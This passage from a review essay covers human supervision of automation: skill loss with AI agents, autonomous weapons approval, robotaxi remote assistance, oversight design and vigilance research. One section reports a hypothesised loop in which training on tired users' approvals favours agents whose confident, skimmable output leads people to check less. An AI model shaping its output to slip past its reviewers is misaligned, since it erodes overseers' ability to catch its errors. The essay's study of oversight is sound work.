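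A supervisor's record while the machine is working may therefore be a poor guide to how well that person would manage alone. In the web game experiment, novices with the agent produced code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that logic puzzle scores achieved with AI overestimated how well people later did without it. Afterwards, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for the rest. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may simply have asked more often. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites an experiment by Sankaranarayanan that found a bigger effect. People who had built software with unrestricted AI failed at 77 per cent of later maintenance tasks without it, compared with 39 per cent for people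 whose AI tool gave more structured support.

None of these experiments shows an expert forgetting how to program. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies mostly cover students, novices and others still learning, while data on skilled workers come mainly from usage logs, which don't record whether anyone gained or lost skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies Bainbridge's irony to agents and warns that people may lose skills or never form them, but the evidence is much better for skills that never form. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of plant operators. Junior programmers who start with agents may never have had the manual practice that lets senior programmers spot a bad edit.

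### Variability as an asset

The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker object to how their own field, human factors, describes people's performance. The field aims to fit people and machines to each other. In *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), they argue that it has compared people with machines since its early days and naturally found people wanting. People vary in how they do a job, and the field has treated this variability as a defect to remove through training, procedures, design and automation.

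Hollnagel and Dekker reply that these remedies work only because people vary how they work. A procedure describes work as its writer imagined it, and the people doing the work have to adapt it to actual conditions. When hospitals introduced a new system for monitoring heart patients during surgery, the anaesthetic teams couldn't follow rapid changes in blood pressure on it. Before every operation they relabelled channels and rearranged windows until they could, and came to call the result the "normal" screen. Researchers who counted only departures from the standard set-up would have recorded these teams as the problem.

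Their other main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing did not tell pilots about the software and insisted that those moving from earlier models needed no extra training. After two fatal crashes, some people blamed the pilots. Hollnagel and Dekker answer that the pilots stood little chance, because nobody had given them the knowledge they needed to improvise.

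This is a fair correction to the idea that people are simply bad supervisors. Accident reports record the failures that operators missed, but many of the failures they prevented are never recorded. However, the paper doesn't measure how often improvisation helps or harms, and variation between people can be dangerous. When Casner and colleagues gave pilots the same false airspeed readings in a simulator, half of them resolved the problem after at most two stall warnings, but one did so only after 13.

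The criticism is also close to Bainbridge's own argument. She too blamed designers for leaving people with tasks that nobody had thought through. People can adapt to a surprise only if they understand the system, and understanding it takes the practice that automation removes. Together, the two papers suggest that supervisors often do badly because their job was designed in a way that hardly anyone could do well.

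### Which skills to keep

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was not an option, giving them practice in a simulator. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is too large to control.

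These remedies have had mixed success. Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, writes that a lack of manual practice has since contributed to an aviation accident. Bainbridge recognised that nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, and she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of set responses. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in airline training handled Casner and colleagues' three faults no better than those who didn't, possibly because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures.

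Practice takes time and money, so it matters which skills are worth keeping. Defenders of automation can reasonably argue that people have always dropped skills that machines made unnecessary, and that a person with AI is often more capable than before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do. About 37 per cent described work they couldn't do before, and 12 per cent described new kinds of work, such as building for AI agents and directing them. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI tools, but tests of the old skills don't measure the new ones. The paper also warns that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to provide the missing judgment.

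A programmer can forget the exact commands of a language with little loss if an agent can always supply them, but one who can no longer tell that a program will delete the wrong files can't supervise the agent. For machines that move, the need for skill depends largely on what happens when the automation can't continue. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically wherever this is simple and cheap. Nobody has to stay in practice at rescuing a machine that can reliably stop itself in a safe place. But an airliner at cruising height can't stop, so somebody on board still has to know how to fly it.

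## Two alternatives to a watching operator: prior approval and automatic safe stops

If people are bad at watching machines that rarely fail, designers can try to avoid relying on them to watch. Campaigners against autonomous weapons want a machine to wait for a person's decision before it does anything grave. Several makers of driverless vehicles instead want a machine that can stop safely on its own, so that nobody has to watch it. Both groups consider a person who only watches, with a stop button within reach, a weak safeguard.

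### Deciding before the strike

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention after someone activates it. The weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches a stored profile, such as the radar signature of a type of warship. The user doesn't choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike (ICRC, 2021).

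The ICRC argues on ethical grounds that responsible decisions about life and death require "effective human deliberation". If nobody has thought about the people a weapon will kill, nobody has taken moral responsibility for killing them or recognised their dignity. Deliberation also allows restraint, because a soldier who may lawfully shoot can still decide not to.

The ICRC adds a legal argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The laws of war forbid attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves, and a person's status can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may look much like one preparing to fire. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, others as a request to talk. A commander who activated the weapon hours earlier can't judge these gestures. The ICRC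 therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

The ICRC doesn't ask for approval of every strike on an object. A warship will still be a military target when the weapon finds it, whereas a civilian lorry is a target only while it carries troops. Commanders can therefore judge strikes on warships in advance, provided they limit the weapon's area, duration and number of strikes tightly enough to foresee what it might hit. Activating the weapon then amounts to approving a batch of possible strikes. The ICRC would also require human supervision with time to intervene, so it keeps the watching operator as a second safeguard in addition to the commander's decision.

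Some campaigners object to approval given so far ahead. Human Rights Watch (2025) told governments discussing a treaty that absolute human control is unnecessary, but that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, "not long before". Somebody has to weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage at that moment, and a kill switch is useful only if the operator has time to press it. Human Rights Watch also distrusts promises to use a weapon only in empty places. Supporters of cluster munitions used to say that armies could safely fire them at tanks in a desert, but armies then fired them into towns. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots rejects autonomous weapons that target people even under human control, so no approval procedure would make them acceptable to its members. It argues that processing people through sensors reduces them to objects.

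Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, comes closest to a rule that failing to object never counts as approval. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) describes five levels of control. At level 4, a program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack, as Patriot crews did in automatic mode. Sharkey calls this unacceptable because the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, while the laws of war require soldiers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. Suppose a crew faces 100 targets whose status is in doubt and reaches a considered decision in time on 80 of them. Under a veto rule, the weapon also strikes the other 20, which nobody has judged, whereas a weapon that needs approval strikes none of those 20.

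Sharkey also considers bare approval inadequate. At level 3, the program selects a target and waits for the operator to approve it, which Sharkey expects to lead to automation bias, where people accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves. In Mary Cummings's experiment with an interface for directing Tomahawk missiles, people using this arrangement were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. Sharkey would accept a program that lists possible targets if the operator has time to deliberate about them, but prefers that a person study the target before starting any attack. That person also needs an up-to-date picture of the area and a quick way to call off the attack. Panellists at an event described by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, agreed that a person with only seconds to approve a target lacks meaningful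 control.

### What waiting costs

Approval takes time, and in some fights there is hardly any. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar ten kilometres away will hit the ship in about 33 seconds. Nobody can deliberate about every missile in a salvo, and the crew may die if they hold fire. Even people who want a decision before grave acts make an exception where doing nothing is more dangerous. The ICRC's proposals, for example, would still allow defensive guns that shoot at incoming missiles while a crew member supervises and can suspend them.

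Approval also depends on a radio link if the person giving it is somewhere else. An enemy who jams the link to a remotely controlled drone can prevent any strike that needs consent, and DARPA had this situation in mind for its CODE aircraft. According to the ICRC, supporters of autonomous weapons expect several military benefits, including the ability to attack without a link, faster attacks and more weapons per soldier. The ICRC responds that the laws of war may require an army to choose a slower weapon, where feasible, if a person could then step in and spare civilians.

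Some supporters also say that machines will obey the laws of war better than people do. The ICRC answers that people use autonomous weapons too, so the proper comparison is between people who choose their targets and people who let the weapon choose. This correction is fair, but it doesn't settle which group would kill fewer civilians, and on that question the ICRC offers reasoning about how the weapons work but no measurements.

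Approval can also become routine, as Sharkey's objection to level 3 implies. More requests make this worse, so a rule of prior approval works best if it covers few actions. In the earlier delivery example, one request in 10,000 was dangerous. If the drone needed consent only for the final descent, one in 500 would be dangerous. The operator would have far fewer harmless requests to get through, but approving 499 in a row could still cause approval fatigue, the decline in attention of people who face many similar requests.

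### Cars that reach safety by themselves

When nobody can supervise an autonomous weapon or switch it off, the ICRC wants it to destroy or neutralise itself. A 1907 treaty already required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. Engineers of driverless vehicles apply similar reasoning. A vehicle that can't go on has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside.

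SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation everywhere). Levels 2 to 4 differ mainly in what they require of a person.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person has to do | What happens when the system can't continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road all the time | The driver takes over, possibly without any warning |
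| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Stay ready to respond to a request | The system asks the driver to take over |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Nothing | The system reaches a minimal risk condition by itself |

A level 2 driver is on the loop for the whole journey. A level 3 driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. Some level 3 cars can also stop by themselves if nobody responds. A level 4 car must be able to do this without relying on a driver, though it may work only on certain streets or in certain weather.

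Google's car project, which later became Waymo, at first relied on drivers much as level 2 systems do. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes a trial that began in autumn 2012, in which Google employees from outside the project borrowed its Lexus cars for the motorway part of their commute. They drove onto the motorway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the software on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed a promise to do so and knew that cameras were filming them.

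The volunteers liked the cars. One said that, without the strain of traffic, she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family. But they soon stopped watching the road properly, and one turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Arab News, 2017) reports that videos from 2013 showed others putting on makeup and falling asleep. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive in 2017, said the company gave up the feature a couple of days after the napping incident. Engineers had considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but they decided to build cars that would never need to hand over control.

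Waymo's account of its own change of plan includes no comparison group or count of how many volunteers misbehaved. The company also had a commercial reason to argue against rivals whose cars relied on drivers. The lapses are still informative, because employees who had signed a promise and were on camera had more reason to behave than ordinary customers would. Other carmakers drew a different conclusion. Tesla, for example, still sells a system called Full Self-Driving that the driver has to supervise constantly.

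### Advice without steering

When one of Waymo's driverless taxis encounters something its software can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, staff provide remote assistance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. The company's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that these assistants don't continuously monitor a car or a group of cars. They answer specific requests from the software, which can use or reject the advice.

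Seven companies gave more detail in February and March 2026, when they replied to questions from US Senator Edward Markey. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the remote staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks to dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. According to Waymo's letter, its cars send a request when a situation is ambiguous, even if they could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available assistant certified for that type of question, such as whether the cabin is clean or how to get round an obstacle.

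An answer takes seconds. Meanwhile, the car keeps making its own driving decisions, and it usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. If it does receive advice, the software checks it against current conditions. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. After helping, the assistant returns to a pool and may next help a different car.

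This spares people from watching for rare events, which they do badly, but it also removes the person who might have noticed a problem that the software missed. If a drone's cameras don't detect a wire, the drone won't request help with it. Even so, Waymo reports that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. A car without a real-time supervisor can evidently be much safer than an ordinary driver. Few serious crashes remain for a supervisor to prevent, though the comparison can't show whether a supervisor would have prevented some of them.

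The software may also fail to reject bad advice. It can reject a path with a cyclist in it because it can detect the cyclist, but it asks for help when it is unsure how to read the scene, and it may then have no good basis for recognising a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on an assistant's incorrect information.

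### When there is nowhere safe to stop

Motional, another robotaxi company, combines an automatic stop with prior approval. Its letter describes a car that meets unfamiliar traffic controls at a pick-up point. The car stops safely and proposes a plan, and an assistant approves the plan or suggests another. The passengers lose a little time, but nobody is in danger while the car waits.

Prior approval and automatic stops both work well when doing nothing is safe. It is usually safe for a weapon to hold fire or for a car to wait at a kerb. An airliner in flight has no safe way to stop, and a small drone over a crowd has at best a parachute. Even a "minimal risk" stop on the road can be dangerous, since a car that can't reach the shoulder may have to stop in a lane where others are doing 70 mph. Many cars stopping at once can also cause problems. Waymo acknowledged that its cars added to congestion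 when they stopped at darkened junctions during a San Francisco power cut.

Markey's staff object that the companies assume a car can always pull off the road without advice. If a car needed advice to escape a life-threatening situation, a late answer could be fatal. Waymo and Zoox reply that their assistants don't have to answer in time to prevent a collision, because the car brakes and swerves by itself. That is a good answer for the seconds before a crash, but it doesn't cover a car that has already stopped in a lane open to traffic. Two of the seven companies have given their remote staff a way to move such a car.

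| Company | What remote staff can do | Whether they can move the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve those that the vehicle proposes | No |
| Motional | Approve a proposed path or suggest another | No |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car a short distance | Yes, by direct control at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
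| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Only by prompting a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | No |

Tesla says in its letter that remote staff take direct control only after trying everything else, and only when the car's software grants access. They do this to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for somebody to reach it. Waymo's tool has a narrower use. Specially trained staff could prompt a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a high-speed road to creep onto the shoulder at fixed steering angles. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training and denies having remote drivers.

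Both tools bring back part of Bainbridge's problem, because someone who almost never moves a car has to move one in an awkward place. The low speed limits make mistakes less serious than they would be when taking over an aircraft, but a car moving at 2 mph is exposed to fast traffic until it leaves the lane.

Markey also asked how often vehicles request help, and how often a person's answer changes what the vehicle does. All seven companies refused to say. May Mobility wrote that such figures aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and argued that a count of requests reveals little because its cars resolve most of them without help.

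Waymo is right about the raw count, but this is a reason to publish both numbers Markey asked for. Suppose one car requests help every ten miles and follows the answer one time in 20, so it depends on a person once every 200 miles. A second car that requests help every 50 miles and always follows the answer makes a fifth as many requests but depends on a person four times as often.

The companies reported some progress. Waymo said that its cars make fewer requests per mile than they used to. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. This suggests that its cars have learned to get round such obstacles, but the total number of interactions may not have fallen. Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* that Markey had asked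 the federal road safety agency to investigate and was working on legislation. Regulators know that these vehicles drive without a supervisor, but they can't tell how often the vehicles would get stuck without an adviser unless the companies provide the missing figures.

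## The view that reliable supervision can be designed

Where a machine can't safely stop and wait, someone still has to notice problems and step in. Some researchers accept most of what Bainbridge wrote about how badly people do this. They conclude that if operators fail because engineers left them an arbitrary collection of tasks, engineers could specify the operator's task as carefully as they specify a brake, and then test whether people can do it.

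A brake specification sets the distance within which a car must stop. A similar specification for a drone operator might require that nine in ten people, three hours into a shift, take no more than four seconds to notice a wire the drone has failed to detect. If most people fail, the designers have to change the job or stop relying on the operator.

### Four conditions for effective supervision

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of supervision to be reducing risk. They argue that to do this, a supervisor needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and fitting intentions. On this view, someone supervising the delivery drone described earlier, which descends towards a wire unless somebody stops it, would need all four.

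The operator has power over the outcome if pressing the stop button halts the drone within the eight seconds before it reaches the wire. A broken button, or one whose signal arrives too late, is only a "pseudo-option". The operator still has power if stopping would delay the parcel, because an unattractive option is still a real one.

Access to the facts means knowing enough to choose well. The operator has to see the wire, realise that the drone hasn't detected it, and know that the button will leave the drone hovering safely. The operator doesn't need to know why the camera missed the wire.

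Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. An exhausted or drunk operator may lack it, but so may a healthy one. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. On their account, an operator whose attention has drifted by the 400th uneventful flight lacks something the job requires, and can't realistically fix this with more willpower.

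Fitting intentions means wanting to prevent harm while giving proper weight to other interests. An operator whose pay depends on completed deliveries has a reason to let a doubtful descent continue, and so does one who must write a report after every stop. For this reason, Sterz and colleagues think that holding supervisors accountable can either help or backfire. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of screens and jobs. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from supervising badly, though satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

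The operator needs all four conditions at the same moment. If each is present on 90 per cent of occasions, independently of the others, all four are present together on only about 66 per cent. Real lapses probably tend to occur together, since a tired operator also sees less, but a designer who improves only the stop button may still gain little.

Some evidence suggests that the conditions affect one another. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. The experiment measured these feelings, not who could have prevented the crash.

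A designer can use the four conditions to find gaps in a set of rules. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Sterz and colleagues point out that the article doesn't mention understanding the input. A drone operator might correctly read the message "garden clear" without knowing that the camera lens is dirty.

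Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague in their conditions, because a factory robot and a university admissions program need different kinds of control. Someone still has to work out what is sufficient for each system.

### Working out what the operator needs

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, offer a method for this called interdependence analysis. Engineers often divide a job into pieces and give each piece to either the person or the machine. Johnson and colleagues object that the two often need to help each other with the same piece. Their method has four steps:

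1. Break the job into subtasks, and write down the sensing, knowledge, decisions and physical abilities that each one requires.
2. List who could perform each subtask and who could support them. Then swap the roles, since a robot can also support a person.
3. Rate each performer as reliable, less than fully reliable, able to do only part of the subtask, or unable to do it. Rate each supporter's help as essential, as improving reliability, as improving efficiency, or as impossible.
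4. Choose which kinds of help the system will allow, and derive what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.

Something is observable if the other party can see its relevant state. A machine is predictable if people can rely on what it will do next, and directable if they can change what it does.

Imagine a robot that crawls through an empty pipeline looking for corrosion while an operator supervises from a van. The ratings here are invented.

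| Subtask | Robot | Operator | Observable | Predictable | Directable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive along clear pipe | Reliable | Can't help | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| Find corrosion | Misses some | Can find some of what the robot misses | Images of the whole pipe, including parts the robot passed as sound | When the robot will move on | Operator can send it back for another look |
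| Judge whether it can cross debris | Often wrong | Can usually tell from a picture | The debris and its height | Robot will stop and ask before crossing | Operator's answer sends it across or back |
| Decide whether to order repairs | Can't do it | Can do it with the robot's measurements | Wall thickness, location and margin of error | Robot will wait for the decision | Operator can request another measurement |

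A display that opened only when the robot requested help would work for debris but not for corrosion, because the robot won't request help with corrosion it misses. The operator therefore has to see the parts of the pipe that the robot classifies as sound. The robot drives without the operator's help, so the engineers must make its driving reliable.

The designers can turn these entries into tests. They could show operators recorded footage of corrosion that the robot is known to miss, and count how much the operators find in the first hour and in the fourth. If the count falls sharply, the designers might slow the robot down, shorten the shift or fit a better sensor. They then have to repeat the analysis, because a change that helps with one subtask can make another harder.

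Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 DARPA contest in which 26 teams operated a simulated humanoid robot in disaster-relief tasks, over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. Their team came first with 52 points, and the runner-up scored 39.

For one subtask, picking up a hose, the team first recorded the movements of a successful attempt as a script, which the robot replayed from start to finish. This kept failing because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then made the script run one step at a time and show each movement in advance. Finally, they let the operator change, repeat or skip any step. Over five runs in the contest, the operator used 50 scripts and intervened in half of them. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered each time.

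The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1 per cent required control of individual joints. A designer who went by frequency of use would have removed that control, but without it the team would have failed three of the five runs.

A single contest can't separate the effect of the method from the skill of the team, which also put great effort into making the robot walk reliably. Each attempt lasted at most half an hour, and the operator was busy with one robot throughout. The result is good evidence that people can rescue an unreliable machine if they can see and change what it is doing, but not that they can stay alert while supervising a reliable one.

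### Automation that adjusts to the operator's load

Adaptive automation changes the division of work as an operator's workload changes, taking tasks from operators who are overloaded, as in an emergency, and returning them when operators have too little to do. According to a research letter from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, researchers see it as a promising remedy for complacency, fading manual skills and lost situation awareness. Returning tasks to operators is thus meant to give them the practice that Bainbridge said automation takes away.

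Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) describe the process as a loop in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. The system monitors signs of load, such as pupil size, heart rhythm or the number of tasks in progress, to estimate how hard the operator is working. It switches a task when the estimate crosses a threshold. The estimate is hard to get right because bodily signals are noisy and vary between people.

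Even a well-timed switch has a downside, which Rowan (2023) set out to measure in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*. Forty people, mostly military officers, performed four simulated cockpit tasks at once for 20 minutes. They kept a circle on a target with a joystick, responded to warning lights, answered radio calls and managed fuel. Every five minutes, the software switched the joystick task between manual and automatic, regardless of how busy the person was.

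Overall, participants rated their workload lower when the joystick task was automatic (about 37 on a scale from 0 to 100) than when it was manual (about 50). But their pupils, which widen with mental effort, were larger for up to 30 seconds after a switch than before it. Rowan concludes that even a switch that takes work away can add to the load at first. Performance did not change significantly around the switches, so these participants apparently coped with the extra effort.

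Fifteen of the 40 participants also didn't immediately notice that the joystick task had become automatic, despite six visible or audible cues. In an earlier experiment in the same series, six of the first seven participants never noticed and kept moving a joystick that had no effect.

If each switch adds to the operator's load for 30 seconds, switching every five minutes raises the load a tenth of the time, and switching every minute raises it half the time. A truly adaptive system would also have a problem that Rowan's timer couldn't reveal, because it would take over a task when the operator was already overloaded and so least able to handle the added load of the switch.

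Vogl and colleagues came closer to those conditions. Their system calculated load from the tasks on the screen and switched tasks when the load became too high or too low. Twenty-four Army aviators each completed four sessions, which combined two kinds of display with two kinds of handover. One display showed the automation's state and reasons in detail, and the other showed much less. In one kind of handover, the pilots agreed to each switch. In the other, the system switched tasks without their agreement.

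The fuller display increased the pilots' workload, which the researchers had expected it to reduce, and the pilots understood the situation better with the sparser display. Pilots who could agree to each switch also understood the situation better, and relied on the automation more appropriately, than pilots who had switches imposed on them. Overall, results were best with the sparse display and voluntary switches, and worst with the full display and imposed switches.

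Displaying more information about a machine doesn't necessarily make it observable. Johnson and colleagues warned that too much information can be as harmful as too little. Voluntary switching fails when a pilot loses consciousness and can't agree to hand over a task. Vogl and colleagues cite an argument that imposed switches may be a vital safety net in such cases.

Both experiments kept people busy with several tasks, so neither shows whether returning work to an idle operator would keep them alert through a quiet night shift. Brian Hilburn notes that designers may have to give up some of the workload reduction to keep operators involved. Employers who bought the automation to save labour may not welcome that.

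### Friction and rotation for people who supervise AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that the companies behind AI agents tell users to check the agents' work but give them almost no means of doing it well. Users must supervise an agent while they have a job to finish, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anybody can review them.

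People respond to the burden of supervision by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and her co-authors cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because continued use of agents weakens the judgement and skill that checking requires.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals as a training signal. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training could favour agents that write that way, which would encourage users to check even less. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it in a working agent.

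Their first remedy is friction, meaning deliberate extra effort at chosen points. Users might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't colour their view. Before a high-stakes approval, the program might ask users what evidence would change their mind. The agent might also have to wait for explicit verification before a consequential step, and present several options instead of one to accept or reject.

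Displays should help people judge related actions together. The agent would finish a logical unit of work, software would check whatever needs no human judgement, and the user would then see all the changes at once. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. The user first writes down which tables ought to change. The agent then converts a copy, and the display lists every table it altered. A table that isn't on the user's list stands out, whereas the user might have missed it if it had been the 31st of 40 separate requests.

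Mitchell and colleagues ask as much of employers as of developers. They say staff should take enforced breaks, share long watches, and rotate between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. Staff should also regularly practise the underlying work unaided. Training should teach them which errors to expect from an agent and how to recognise when their attention is fading. Nobody should approve work they stand to benefit from, and employers should drop targets that reward sheer output.

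Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output to check whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses one might need a break, a different task or more training. Planted errors, breaks and rotation still work when a reviewer's judgement is failing, while a question about evidence helps only if the reviewer is alert enough to think about it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to rate their staff.

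### The cost of slower work and the lack of tests

These measures take time, and people often use agents to save it. The auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, by contrast, frees users from having to approve every command. The time lost depends heavily on which actions require a written judgement. If an agent makes 60 requests a day and the user spends two minutes writing a judgement before each, the user loses two hours. If only the five irreversible actions require one, the user loses ten minutes. Mitchell and colleagues favour this selective approach, and want limits on the agent's freedom that reserve human attention for decisions that need it.

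They don't estimate how much time their measures would take. They concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, but reply that preference is a poor guide because people also like fluent, confident answers that lead them to check less. This is a reasonable answer to a complaint about convenience, but not to an employer who has dropped output targets and still has to pay for the slower work. That employer would want to know how many serious errors the extra time prevents.

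Nobody can yet give a good figure for agents. Much of the evidence comes from older automation and from AI that produces a single recommendation. Sterz and colleagues report that forcing people to think about a case before deciding seems to partly reduce the influence of the machine's answer, and that training and similar aids have had inconsistent results. Mitchell and colleagues call for experiments on their own proposals. They don't think it is safe to wait for users to adapt to agents as people did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions while the user tries to follow a plan with many steps.

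Testing an agent's supervisor is also harder than testing the supervisor of a pipeline robot. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that established methods assume people can supervise the system. They left testing this assumption to later work, partly because it requires both a stable system and experiments with human operators. An agent that retains information from earlier tasks may behave differently two months after its operators passed their test.

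Richard and colleagues recommend setting conditions under which test evidence expires, and continuing to test after the system enters service. Planted errors would suit continued testing because an employer can add them to ordinary work every week. But they measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, and an agent whose behaviour has changed may make other kinds.

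## Whether people can keep watching a system that rarely fails

Planted errors can show that a supervisor has stopped noticing things, but not why. Psychologists have studied that question since the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed more echoes the longer they sat at the screen.

### Mackworth's clock

The psychologist Norman Mackworth reduced the radar operator's job to watching a blank dial with a single pointer. The pointer moved one small step every second and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Military volunteers watched it alone for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double step. Each half hour contained 12 double steps, between 45 seconds and ten minutes apart.

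The volunteers missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour, about 26 per cent in the second and about 28 per cent in the last. Most of this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, had occurred by the second half hour. Later researchers found similar declines in people watching for intruders on computer networks, supervising partly automated trains and controlling industrial processes.

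Even at the end of two hours, the volunteers caught more than seven double steps in ten. But they were shown 24 an hour, which is a lot by the standards of supervision. The drone operator who meets one undetected wire in 83 hours of flying would see about 2,000 double steps in the same time at Mackworth's clock, and people generally miss a larger share of signals when the signals are rarer.

Psychologists disagree about why detection declines during a watch. One explanation, underload, is that the task is too dull to hold anyone's attention, so the mind wanders. People do report more stray thoughts as a watch goes on. Mackworth also found that telephoning volunteers mid-session to ask them to do better restored detection for a while. That would be hard to explain if they had simply run out of mental energy.

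Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews offered a rival to the boredom explanation in 2008. They argued that staring at a dull display is hard work and uses up a limited capacity for effort faster than the capacity recovers. People rate vigilance tasks as demanding and feel more stressed afterwards. Detection also falls faster when the signals are harder to distinguish, although a harder task ought to be less boring. Blood flow to the brain declines during a watch, but hardly changes in people who look at the same display with nothing to detect.

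Some of the decline may come from people's expectations rather than from boredom or exhaustion. As people learn how rare the signals are, they may want stronger evidence before they press the key, so they miss more signals but also raise fewer false alarms.

The dispute affects the choice of remedy, since a bored operator needs something to do and an exhausted one needs rest. Mackworth's volunteers did better with shorter watches, with breaks, and with feedback on their performance. An employer can use any of these without knowing which account is right. Giving a bored operator more tasks is riskier, because the operator may focus on them and stop checking the machine.

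### Trusting a machine that has usually been right

Complacency means checking a system too little because it has usually been right. It differs from the vigilance decrement, which grows with time spent watching and affected Mackworth's volunteers even though they weren't relying on the clock to do anything for them. Complacency grows with the system's good record and with the other demands on a person's attention, so it can affect a well-rested operator in the first minute of a shift.

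In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of how complacency about automation affects performance. In a simple flight simulation, their volunteers had to keep a marker on target with a joystick, manage the fuel and monitor a set of engine gauges, all at the same time. An automatic system also monitored the gauges and corrected most of the faults, and the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed.

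Some volunteers used automation that handled a constant share of the faults, either 87.5 per cent or about 56 per cent. For the others, the share alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. The volunteers with variable automation caught about 82 per cent of the faults that it missed, while those with constant automation caught about 33 per cent. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes.

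When people had only the gauges to monitor, they very efficiently detected the faults that the automation missed, whether or not it behaved consistently, so they could evidently see them. When they also had to handle a joystick and fuel tanks, those whose automation behaved consistently had apparently stopped looking at the gauges.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. Somebody with three jobs can't watch them all at once, and it makes sense to look least often at the one that least often needs attention. On their view, people are complacent only if they check less often than the risk justifies. This is a fair point about blame, but people who check sensibly can still miss a lot. A driver who glances at the road every ten seconds will catch only about 30 per cent of hazards that last three seconds.

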